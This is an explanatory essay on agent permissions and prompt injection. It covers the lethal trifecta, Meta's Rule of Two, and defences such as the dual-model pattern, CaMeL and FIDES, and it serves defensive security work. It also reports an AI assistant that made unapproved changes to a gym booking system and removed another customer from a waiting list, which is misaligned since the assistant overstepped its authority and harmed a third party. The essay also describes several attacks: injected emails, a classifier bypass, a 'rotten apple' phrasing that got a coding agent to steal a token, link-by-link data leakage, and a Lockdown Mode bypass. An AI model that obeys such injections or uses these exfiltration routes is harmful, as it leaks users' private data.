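# Why the most valuable AI agent deployments need the most dangerous permissions

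## What agents are permitted to do, and why useful permissions create risk

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. Firms use agents to answer email, write software and update customer records, and someone has to decide what each agent may read, change and send. Those permissions determine both how much the agent can do for its owner and how much damage it can do if an outsider takes control of it or it makes a mistake. The most useful combination of permissions is largely the same as the most dangerous one.

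### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text, but it can request tools by name. A tool is an ordinary software function, such as one that lists the files in a folder or sends an email. *What is an agent?* (Wickham, 2026) describes how the model uses them. The model receives a description of each tool along with the user's request. When it needs a tool, it outputs a request in a fixed format. A program called the harness runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. The model then either answers or requests another tool.

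Wickham's example has two tools, one that lists files and one that deletes them. The user asks the model to delete every csv file (a common format for tables). The model requests the list, receives five file names, requests two deletions and reports that it has finished. The user didn't name the two files, so the model had to identify them from the list. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, summarizes this as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

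The model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness sends it the whole conversation each time, including the instructions, the tool results and the model's earlier output. This text is called the context, and it serves as the agent's short-term memory. A session is one run of the loop with one context, and it ends when the harness starts again with an empty context. Sessions matter for security because a sentence that enters the context at the second step can still affect what the agent does at the fortieth.

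An agent's permission set is everything it may read, change and send in one session. The set depends on which tools the harness offers and which accounts those tools can reach. If the harness offers a tool for reading mail but none for sending it, the agent can draft a reply but can't send it.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them. The term dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a passage into French. The passage was an order to ignore those directions and output a silly phrase, and GPT-3 obeyed it. It did so again when Goodside's instructions warned that the text might contain a trick.

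Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases. A vulnerable program builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor can type a command and have the database run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with current designs.

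In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that engineers can enforce the line between commands and data in a database, but a language model only predicts what comes next in a sequence of text. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text ordering the model to approve the candidate, the model receives the request and the order as parts of one sequence. Agents make this worse because they keep adding to the sequence. Wang, Li and colleagues' 2026 survey of 78 papers, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describes a single context in which only textual markers separate trusted instructions from untrusted tool results.

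Developers do train models to respect those markers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much this training affects a model's internal workings. They wrapped identical passages in different markers, such as user, tool result or the model's own reasoning, and trained a classifier to recognise each marker's effect on the model's internal activity. In a conversation about gardening with the correct markers, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average 85 percent probability of being reasoning. The figure was still 85 percent when the researchers relabelled the entire conversation as user text, so the style of the reasoning had affected the model's internal activity more than its label had.

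This confusion also predicted which attacks worked. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where measured confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. This is a correlation, but a separate experiment suggests the link is causal. When the researchers reworded forged reasoning to remove the imitated style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

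Newer models are much harder to fool. Willison (2026) reported on a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, trying to extract a secret. None succeeded, so the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, was zero. This result would put the true rate below about 0.05 percent with 95 percent confidence only if the emails were independent draws from everything an attacker might ever send, which they were not. Willison cautioned that 6,000 failures offer no guarantee against somebody with a more sophisticated approach. Models can often tell their user's instructions from an outsider's text, but nobody can yet promise that they always will.

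In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from accident or error. In 1988, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described a program that had authority to write in the directory containing a company's billing file. A user without that authority gave the program the billing file's name as the place to put some output, and the program overwrote the file.

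David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it state on whose authority it is acting, but he argues that no such repair exists for a language model. He therefore advises planning for the worst case, in which a successful injection does whatever harm the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

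### The three permissions

How bad that worst case is depends on the agent's permissions. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the combination that lets an attacker steal private data (exfiltration): access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content is any text or image that an outsider could have written or altered, such as an inbound email or a web page. Even a tool that loads an image from a web address counts as external communication, because the address can contain stolen text.

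Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises developers to let an unsupervised agent hold no more than two of three such properties in a session. Its third property, the ability to "change state or communicate externally", is broader than the last one in Willison's trifecta. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a file or paying a bill. Meta's rule therefore covers an agent that reads outsiders' messages and can wipe a customer database but can't send anything out, which the trifecta does not. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the change because the trifecta covers only data theft, and injected instructions can do more harm than that.

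From here on, "the three permissions" means access to private data or sensitive systems, exposure to untrusted content, and outbound action (changing something outside the agent's session or sending information out of it). "Lethal trifecta" still has Willison's narrower meaning.

### Email-Bot with two permissions and with three

Meta's running example is a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new mail from various senders, searches the existing inbox for context and sends replies on its owner's behalf. Suppose the owner runs a small business and tries removing each permission in turn.

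If Email-Bot is denied access to untrusted content, it can still search the archive and send mail, but it processes only messages from people the owner trusts. It can remind a colleague about a late report or answer a business partner using the record of their past dealings. It can't handle mail from new customers or unfamiliar suppliers, which for many businesses is the mail most worth delegating. To reach the bot, an attacker has to take over a trusted person's account or write something that person forwards. The archive also needs filtering, since it holds years of mail from outsiders.

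If Email-Bot loses access to private data instead, it can read and answer a new message but can't see the archive, contacts or calendar. It can still acknowledge receipt and tell people the opening hours. Meta's version runs in a test environment, where an injection can't do any harm that matters. A bot that answers real mail is less safe, because an attacker could make it send fraudulent offers from the owner's address. Willison, posting on Hacker News as simonw, raised the same objection that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm even when there is no private data to steal. Removing private data is also difficult in practice because unread mail is itself private. Password-reset links arrive through the same channel as spam, so an email tool can hardly let the bot read outsiders' messages without also giving it some private data.

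Without outbound action, Email-Bot can still read everything, sort the day's mail, summarise it in the light of earlier threads and draft replies, but it can't send anything. This is probably the most useful of the three cut-down versions, though every reply has to wait for the owner. Meta would also let the bot write to trusted recipients, or send a draft once a person has checked it. An attacker can still corrupt what the owner sees, for example by making the summary omit a complaint or putting the wrong bank details in a draft. The attacker can't steal data as long as the block on sending is complete, but designers sometimes overlook a way for data to get out. Willison (2026) described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork through which messages sent only to the agent's own user could leak files when the user opened them.

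With all three permissions restored, Email-Bot can handle a customer's late-night request for a copy of the March invoice and a later delivery date. It reads the message, finds the invoice, checks the calendar and replies, and the owner learns of it in the morning. An attacker can also email the bot overnight. In Meta's scenario, a spam email contains instructions for the bot to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them with its own email tool. In Willison's example, an attacker sends a friendly note asking the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails and then delete them. This is arguably worse, since it could turn access to one mailbox into access to every account that resets its password there.

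### Why the value and the danger coincide

The three permissions are complements in the economist's sense: each is worth more when the others are present. Write V for the value of a permission set to the owner, and P, U and O for private data, untrusted content and outbound action. For outbound action, complementarity means that

V(P, U, O) − V(P, U) > V(U, O) − V(U)

The bot on the right can send mail but sees only new messages, so its owner gets only polite acknowledgements. The bot on the left can also read the owner's archive, so it can complete work for the owner. Likewise, reading strangers' mail is more useful to a bot that can look up the answer and send it, and access to an archive is more useful to a bot that receives questions about its contents.

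Losses from data theft follow the same pattern in an extreme form. They are close to zero when an agent has any two of the permissions, if the block on the third holds, but with all three the whole mailbox could be stolen. A firm that grants permissions one at a time will therefore tend to find that the last one, whichever it is, adds the most usefulness and nearly all of the theft risk.

Serving the customer and stealing from the owner take the same steps: reading an outsider's message, looking up something private, and sending something out. This overlap comes from the task itself, not from how engineers build email tools. Wang and colleagues stress that many real tasks require an agent to choose its actions based on what it finds along the way. These include data-dependent tasks, in which untrusted content must determine what the agent does next. The customer's request is an example, because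 the customer's message properly determines which file the bot fetches. A rule against ever acting on outsiders' text would stop both the theft and the service. Letting the bot reply only to the sender would not stop the theft, because the attacker is also a sender.

The customer who requests the March invoice has a right to it, unlike the thief who requests the inbox. Limits based on this difference help. For example, a bot that can open only a verified sender's records gives a thief very little. But somebody has to write such limits in advance for each kind of request, and much of the bot's appeal was that nobody had to foresee the requests.

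Least privilege does not remove this risk either, because the smallest permission set that can run an inbox unattended includes reading, searching and sending mail. A manager who reviews these permissions one by one may see nothing wrong, since an email assistant obviously needs each one. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that, for agents in general, permissions that look harmless individually can create a risk in combination that this kind of review misses.

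This is a tendency, and some agents are exceptions. Wickham's file-deleting agent works in a folder of its owner's own files and does its whole job without reading anything written by a stranger. How much a firm gives up by withholding a permission depends on how much of its work resembles the csv example and how much resembles the customer email example.

### Attacks and mistakes

An agent can also cause a loss with no attacker anywhere near it. Willison separates the two problems: agents that do damage by accident, such as deleting the wrong files or clearing a live database, and agents that follow instructions somebody has smuggled in. Exposure, the expected loss that a permission set creates, includes both. Over a given period it is roughly

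exposure = (attempted attacks × success rate × loss per success) + (actions taken × error rate × loss per error)

Withholding untrusted content from an agent reduces the risk of attack, but not the risk that the agent will misunderstand its owner. Summer Yue reported that her agent lost an instruction to suggest deletions and wait for approval when the software condensed a long session to save space (quoted in Willison, 2026). Meta lists agent mistakes among the threats that its rule does not cover. Blocking outbound actions reduces both risks, but it also prevents the agent from finishing anything.

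A firm can estimate an agent's error rate from ordinary use, and the rate should stay fairly steady while the work and the model stay the same. An attack success rate measured last month may not hold this month, because attackers choose what to send, watch what works and repeat it, possibly against thousands of agents built on the same model. This is why Willison regards 99 percent protection as a failing grade in security, although an employer might be happy with a clerk who got 99 percent of the filing right. A firm can also undo many accidental deletions from backups, but it cannot take back an archive that a thief has already copied.

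### Four positions on what firms should do

The most cautious people would withhold one of the three permissions from any unsupervised agent. When a task needs all three, they would require human approval, meaning a person's consent before the agent takes a particular action. Supporters of information-flow control would grant all three permissions, label data by its origin and secrecy, and have ordinary software block any action that the labels forbid. Others would rely on models trained to resist injection, backed by automatic review, in which a second model allows or blocks each action in place of a person. Some would treat exposure as a business risk, which a firm weighs against what the agent earns and then limits, insures against or absorbs.

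## The case for withholding one of the three permissions

Many vendors sell prompt injection filters, often built on a second language model, that block any incoming text resembling an injected instruction. The vendors tend to advertise that these filters catch 95 percent of attacks. Willison considers even 99 percent a failing grade, because an attacker can keep trying. This leads to the most cautious position, that the only dependable way to prevent data theft is never to give one agent all three permissions in the lethal trifecta.

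### Why a 99 percent filter fails

The Economist argued in September 2025 that AI engineers should copy Victorian engineers, who overbuilt everything because they couldn't rely on the quality of their iron. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* on his blog, mostly accepts this advice for software built on language models but rejects it for security. A spare girder helps because flawed girders fail by chance, but a second filter helps less because an attacker looks for flaws and can keep adjusting one message until it passes both filters.

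In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Willison summarises, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (talking a model out of its own safety rules). The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. The researchers used adaptive attacks, including one in which an attacking model revised its attempts based on the defended system's responses, over 32 sessions of five rounds each. Adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, and the 500 people in a contest for $20,000 collectively defeated all 12.

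Models have improved since then, as the 6,000 failed emails to Claude Opus 4.6 suggest, so the 90 percent figure is a poor guide to current agents. But a defence that stops every attack on a fixed list may still stop few of the attacks designed specifically to beat it.

Two attacks in Willison's collection illustrate the problem. Microsoft 365 Copilot had a classifier to catch injected instructions, and the security firm Aim Labs got past it with an email that seemed to instruct its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Another firm, Zenity Labs, wanted a coding agent to steal an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. Models often refuse to steal credentials, so the firm asked the agent to find a "rotten apple", which it described as a long string starting with the same letters as such tokens.

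A filter has to classify text by its meaning, and an attacker can express the same meaning in endless ways. Removing a tool avoids this problem. If the harness has no function that sends data out, the agent can't send any, however the attack is worded. Security engineers call this kind of control deterministic.

The argument is strongest for agents that give an attacker many tries. A bot that answers inbound mail all day allows as many attempts as the attacker wants, and the attacker can learn from its replies what worked. A filter that stops 99 percent of attacks is more useful when a person asks an agent to summarise one web page, because the attacker gets a single try and usually no feedback. But an attacker may put the same page in front of thousands of people. In either case, a lack of successful attacks so far is weak evidence of safety. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher whom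 Willison quotes, warns that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

### Meta's Rule of Two

Google's Chrome team has applied similar reasoning to browser code since 2019. Under its Rule of 2, code may combine at most two of untrustworthy input, high privilege and an unsafe programming language (one in which a small slip can let an attacker take over the program). The team generally refuses to approve features with all three. Reviewers don't have to find a bug first, because the rule limits the damage from bugs nobody has found.

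Meta adapted this to agents in October 2025 as the Agents Rule of Two, which limits an agent to two of the three permissions per session. If a job needs all three and the developer can't split it between sessions, the agent must be supervised, at minimum through human approval of its actions or another reliable check. Meta presents the rule as temporary, until research lets models reliably detect and refuse injected instructions.

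A firm can enforce this kind of rule with a small amount of ordinary code. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which two steps propose permissions for a task and a fixed filter then removes forbidden combinations. In its example policy, if an agent can read the database, the filter removes its permission to send external email or make web requests. This is stricter than Meta's rule because the filter applies whether or not the agent will read anything from outsiders. It would stop a bot from emailing invoices even if the bot took instructions only from its owner.

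### What Meta's three designs give up

Meta illustrates the rule with three hypothetical agents, each missing a different permission.

The travel assistant searches the web and holds a customer's private details, so Meta restricts its outbound actions. The customer has to confirm each one, such as making a reservation or paying a deposit. The assistant may open only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it wrote itself. The customer can no longer tell it to book the first cheap flight that appears overnight. Most people probably want to see a booking before they pay for it, so this design may give up the least.

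The web research assistant fills in forms, sends requests to any site and uses the results to decide where to look next. Meta withholds private data from it. Its browser runs in a sandbox (an environment isolated from other systems) with no saved logins, and the assistant has little information about its user beyond the initial request. It can compare published prices from fifty suppliers, but it can't check them against what the firm paid last year or open the firm's paid subscriptions. The request may also be sensitive, such as one about a planned takeover, so Meta advises developers to tell users how their data might be shared.

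The internal coder writes and runs code across a company's infrastructure, including some of the production systems that serve customers. Meta wants it to work at scale with few interruptions, so the coder keeps access to sensitive systems and outbound action but is denied untrusted content. A filter checks who wrote each piece of data before it enters the context, and people can readmit material it wrongly excludes. Unless someone does, the coder works without public documentation, strangers' bug reports and most open-source code, which human programmers use every day.

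This last restriction is also the hardest to enforce. Many companies connect Zendesk, which receives customers' support emails, to Jira, where programmers track their work, so a stranger's email can automatically become an internal ticket. Zenity Labs used this route for its attack on Cursor's coding agent. Cursor replied that users should limit such connections to trusted content. Willison thought this "pretty difficult" because attackers have so many ways to get text into a model.

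A firm can test which permissions a coding agent can do without. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a method that removes one requested permission, has the agent do the task in a sandbox, and checks whether the resulting software still passes its functional tests. If it does, the agent didn't need that permission for that task. Email tasks have no such tests, so the owner of an inbox has to judge which permissions the agent needs.

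All three designs can still do damage. An attacker who controls the research assistant can make it submit fraudulent forms, and the coding agent can wipe a production system by misreading its instructions. Willison objected to Meta's diagram labeling the combination of untrusted content and outbound action "safe", and he recorded that Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". One of Meta's authors explained that the rule is a minimum bar, meant to prevent the worst results of prompt injection.

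It offers no protection against an agent that pursues its owner's goal in a bad way. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, discussed an AI assistant that, while carrying out its user's request, made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. A firm worried about such cases has to limit what the agent can do, whatever it reads.

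### Switching permissions within a session

Meta also lets an agent exchange one pair of permissions for another partway through a session. In its example, the agent starts by browsing the internet, with access to untrusted content and outbound action but not to private data. It then gains access to internal systems and loses the ability to communicate. The switch is one-way because the context still contains everything the agent read online, including any injected instructions. If the agent could communicate again, an attacker could use those instructions to make it send out private data.

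Meta omits the other cases for brevity, but they follow from the same reasoning, because what is already in the agent's context matters as much as what the agent may do next. An agent that starts with private data and outbound action can begin reading strangers' text if it first gives up outbound action. Giving up access to private data instead wouldn't be enough, because what the agent has already read stays in its context. For the same reason, an agent that has read strangers' web pages can't then have both private data and outbound action, even if it stops browsing.

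Every safe switch within a session therefore ends with outbound action off. If the job has to finish with a message or a payment, the agent needs a person's approval or a new session. The new session helps only if it starts clean, because notes the agent saved while browsing may carry the attacker's text into it.

### Why outbound communication is usually the cheapest permission to cut

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, calls the outbound routes for stolen data "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making an agent far less useful. The other two permissions are harder to withhold because private data is often the reason for having the agent, and untrusted content arrives by too many routes. Outbound messages must pass through functions that the harness controls, where ordinary software can check them. A firm can also restrict them partially, for example by allowing only messages to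 known colleagues or requests to a short list of websites.

Vendors already tend to repair leaks by withholding one permission. Willison has collected dozens of reports of data theft through products from companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the outbound route.

This advice covers only communication. Preventing an agent from deleting records or paying the wrong supplier means restricting more of its useful tools. Even restricting communication would make Email-Bot much less useful, because its job is to answer strangers.

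Outbound routes are also easy to overlook, and Willison himself calls them "almost limitless". His collection includes several that careful designers missed:

- Salesforce let its agent load images only from approved domains, but the company had allowed one of those domains to expire. Researchers registered it and received data about sales leads.
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could by default reach only a list of approved domains, which included Anthropic's own. The security firm Prompt Armor wrote an injection that uploaded the user's files to Anthropic under the attacker's account, where the attacker could collect them.
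- Claude's web tool refused to open addresses that the model had composed, but it would follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and persuaded Claude to spell out private facts by following them. This revealed the user's name, home city and employer.

Defenders of the rule can reply that engineers closed such holes. Salesforce corrected its list and added a check on outbound links. Anthropic stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages. These repairs work however an attack is worded, whereas a filter trained to catch one phrase may miss the next. Narrow routes also slow an attacker down. Paul's links leaked three facts, while an unrestricted email tool could leak an entire mailbox.

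This reply is persuasive when a product's vendor controls every tool and keeps searching for routes. It is weaker when a firm connects tools from several suppliers, because no single vendor is responsible for the combination.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI built Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting, around the idea of cutting outbound communication. It restricts the features through which data could leave, but ChatGPT can still work with private data and text from outsiders. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting on 13 February for enterprise, education, healthcare and teachers' plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and small business plans.

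OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the setting's restrictions. ChatGPT browses only cached copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers. The setting turns off deep research, which compiles long reports from the web, and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, and code it writes in its Canvas editor can't reach the network. Users can still upload files and generate images.

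For connected apps on personal accounts, the setting blocks live access to outside services, and changes made through the apps, when these conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps to allow, and OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of each action. It rates an action as high risk if an attacker might see its effect, and medium risk if only trusted people could. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk of leaking data, but it still gives the agent access to data that an attacker could try to steal.

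The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* judged that these restrictions remove most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. Cutting outbound communication may sacrifice less than cutting either of the other two permissions, but it still removes most of the value for work that depends on the live web.

OpenAI also says some risks remain. Injected instructions can still reach the model through an uploaded file or a cached page and make its answers wrong. Data can still leak through apps the user has enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, or new techniques. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and personal users can turn the setting off for a single chat.

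In November 2026 researchers demonstrated one such escape. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that they used HTML popups to bypass Lockdown Mode and reach a user's entire chat history, and that OpenAI patched the flaw. Brinsa's *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (2026) credits the security firm Check Point and says that the data left through a convenience feature missing from OpenAI's list of restrictions. OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode to close outbound routes and still missed one, so a firm with fewer security engineers should expect to miss some too.

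OpenAI says Lockdown Mode is "not necessary for most users" and designed it for a small group with higher security needs, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. Other users have ChatGPT's standard protections, and OpenAI wants them to decide whether a connected feature is worth its risk. To help them, it labels some features that use the network "Elevated Risk". In June, OpenAI said in its FAQ that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk" but could grow as attackers improve, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. OpenAI has since dropped that wording and now calls prompt injection a known security risk on its help page.

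Willison welcomed the setting, but he inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. This is compatible with OpenAI's advice, because an ordinary user's expected loss may be small if few people would bother to attack them, even if an attack could succeed. A company whose agent holds thousands of customers' records can't assume that attackers won't bother, since those records are worth the effort.

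### What the security agencies advise on privileges

Government agencies are stricter than Meta in some respects. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. For repetitive work, the agencies also suggest considering whether to simplify or drop the process instead of automating it.

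A procurement agent illustrates the danger. A company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews these permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises one of the agent's minor tools and gains all of the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

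Most of the advice on privileges would prevent some part of this story. The agencies want strict least privilege, with access limited to particular resources, operations and periods of time. An agent's credentials should expire when the job ends, and each high-impact action should need credentials issued for it. The system should check authorisation at every request, since an attacker can exploit a stale approval. An agent should never be able to change its own privileges.

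The agencies also want human approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as network egress (sending data out of the network), system resets and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, never the agent.

The guidance recommends dividing work among agents with separate roles, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator", and strictly controlling what passes between them. This resembles the Rule of Two, but it has the same weakness as switching sessions. If the Reader passes a stranger's instructions to an Actuator that trusts the Reader, the two agents together hold all three permissions.

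Meta would allow an agent to handle highly sensitive data unsupervised if it lacked one of the other permissions. The agencies' advice to avoid sensitive tasks would exclude much of that work, including Meta's internal coding agent. The agencies openly accept this loss and tell organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

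### Work that doesn't fit the rule

Meta concedes that some "highly sought-after use cases" will be difficult to fit within its rule, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Email-Bot's overnight replies are this kind of work, as is much of what firms hope to delegate.

Defenders of the rule can answer that it allows an agent all three permissions under supervision, so a firm can let the agent prepare the work and have a person approve only the final step. This works less well when requests are frequent, because people begin to approve them without reading them. Meta itself lists blind confirmation as a way its designs can fail. A firm can also split the job between sessions, if it can keep the stranger's text out of the session that acts. Meta is researching an oversight agent that would take over the approval, but then another model would be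 judging text that an attacker may have influenced.

The disagreement is partly about timing, since Meta's rule lapses once models can reliably refuse injected instructions. In August 2026, after Anthropic reported a test in which no injection succeeded against its newest models, Willison asked for more independent confirmation. He also said he was more determined to find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. For now, if a business follows his advice, Email-Bot will find the March invoice and draft the reply at night, but the customer will wait until someone approves it in the morning.

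## The case for keeping all three permissions and controlling how data flows

Meta's rule is based on the number of permissions an agent has, so an unsupervised agent that is allowed to read strangers' mail, search private files and send messages breaks it even if every email that day comes from a colleague. Supporters of information-flow control consider this too blunt. They would keep all three permissions, check the labels on the data before each action, and block only the actions that would be dangerous.

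Supporters of this approach claim that an agent with all three permissions is safe as long as untrusted content can never decide a consequential action, such as sending a file or making a payment. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a strict version of this principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted content, its design must make it impossible for that content to trigger an action that harms the system or its environment. The model doesn't have to recognise attacks, provided that it has no power to act on the injections it falls for.

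### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) introduced the basic design, which divides the work between two language models. A privileged model takes the owner's request and can use tools, but it never receives text from outsiders. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. An ordinary program, called the controller, runs the tools and stores their results under names such as $VAR1.

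Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2. When the privileged model requests it, the controller displays $VAR2 to the owner. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary but can't get the inbox forwarded, because the only model that reads the email can't send anything.

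As with a parameterised query in a database, the outsider's text arrives too late to change the command.

Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model only picks a category from a fixed list and the controller checks that the answer is on the list before passing it on. He still called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets outsiders' text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

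### CaMeL

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw in the pattern. Willison (2025) recounts their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without reading the notes. But the quarantined model has to extract the address, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one, so the document goes to the attacker even though every step runs as planned.

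DeepMind's system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), closes this hole by tracking where each value came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. If the program takes an address out of an email, the interpreter records that the address came from the email and is just as untrusted. A rule on the email tool permits sending only to trusted recipients. If the owner's policies already mark Bob's address as trusted, the message goes out. Otherwise, the system can ask the owner.

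Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible mitigation he had seen that didn't just add more AI. However, CaMeL gives up some flexibility. The privileged model writes the program before any data arrives, so it needs the exact format of everything its tools will return. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes adding these formats to the tool descriptions in two benchmarks, a change CaMeL needed to achieve reasonable results. A bigger limitation is that the privileged model can't revise its plan based on what the data contains.

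### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system built at Microsoft. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and adds a second label for secrecy. The secrecy label can mark data as public or secret, but a more useful version lists the people who may read the data.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. It is trusted only if both x and y are trusted, and its permitted readers are the people on both lists:

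readers(x and y combined) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to handle his unanswered emails. One is from Priya, with a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who wants to know the figures but isn't yet allowed to see them. The secrecy label on Priya's email lists Alex and Priya as permitted readers, and the label on Marco's lists Alex and Marco. Only Alex is on both lists, so the software won't let the agent send Marco a reply based on both emails on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could have sent the reply. Secrecy labels can therefore catch some of an agent's own mistakes as well as attacks.

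Language models make labelling harder because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced an answer. FIDES labels every answer as if the whole context had influenced it. One stranger's email in the context would therefore make everything the agent did afterwards untrusted.

To avoid this, FIDES keeps such data in hidden variables, as Willison's controller does, but only when the data would make the context's label more restrictive. The body of an email goes into a variable, while a date stamped by the mail system can stay visible. The planner, which chooses the agent's next step, can pass a hidden variable to a tool, query a quarantined model about it, or open it and work in an untrusted context from then on.

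The planner can also restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer. A yes or no carries one bit of information, which is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the planner read it and still act. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that must find this month's invoices in a set of files and email them to the accounts department. A separate isolated model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file sent to accounts, but can't use it to make the agent send anything else.

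### The two policies

Labels have no effect until a policy refers to them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two policies that they consider enough for most practical cases:

- *Trusted action* permits a tool call only if the planner decided on it in a trusted context. Any details that matter, such as the payee, must be trusted too.
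- *Permitted flow* lets data leave only if every recipient is already entitled to read it.

Tools that only read data don't have to satisfy either policy. Tools that change something must satisfy trusted action, and tools that send data out must satisfy at least one of the two policies.

A message has to meet only one of the two conditions because owners sometimes want to send a confidential file to somebody new. If only trusted data shaped the decision to send it, the software can treat that decision as deliberate. If untrusted content may have shaped the decision, the message must meet the permitted flow condition. An attacker might still cause the agent to send a message, but only to people who could already read its contents.

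### One request, step by step

Suppose Email-Bot's owner asks it to reply to a paper supplier's latest invoice and attach the purchase order that the invoice mentions. The supplier's address is trusted because it comes from the owner's contacts. The owner, the bookkeeper and the supplier may all read the purchase order, which is in a shared folder. The same folder holds a payroll file that only the owner and the bookkeeper may read.

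| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the supplier's latest email | Passes; the body goes into variable A | The owner asked for it, and reading changes nothing |
| Ask the quarantined model which file A refers to | Passes; the answer goes into variable B | The quarantined model has no tools |
| Fetch the file named in B | Passes; the file goes into variable C | Reading changes nothing |
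| Send C, the purchase order, to the supplier | Passes | C is untrusted, but the supplier is one of its readers |
| Send C to the supplier after a hidden instruction has made it the payroll file | Fails | C is untrusted, and the supplier isn't one of its readers |
| Pay the invoice into an account named in A | Fails | The account number is untrusted |

Variable A is untrusted, and only the owner and the supplier may read it. B has the same labels because it derives from A. C inherits them too, because an outsider's email determined which file the agent fetched. Neither attachment can satisfy trusted action, so each must satisfy permitted flow. The purchase order's remaining readers are the owner and the supplier, so the agent can send it. The payroll file's only remaining reader is the owner, so the software blocks the email or asks the owner about it, without needing to detect the hidden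 instruction.

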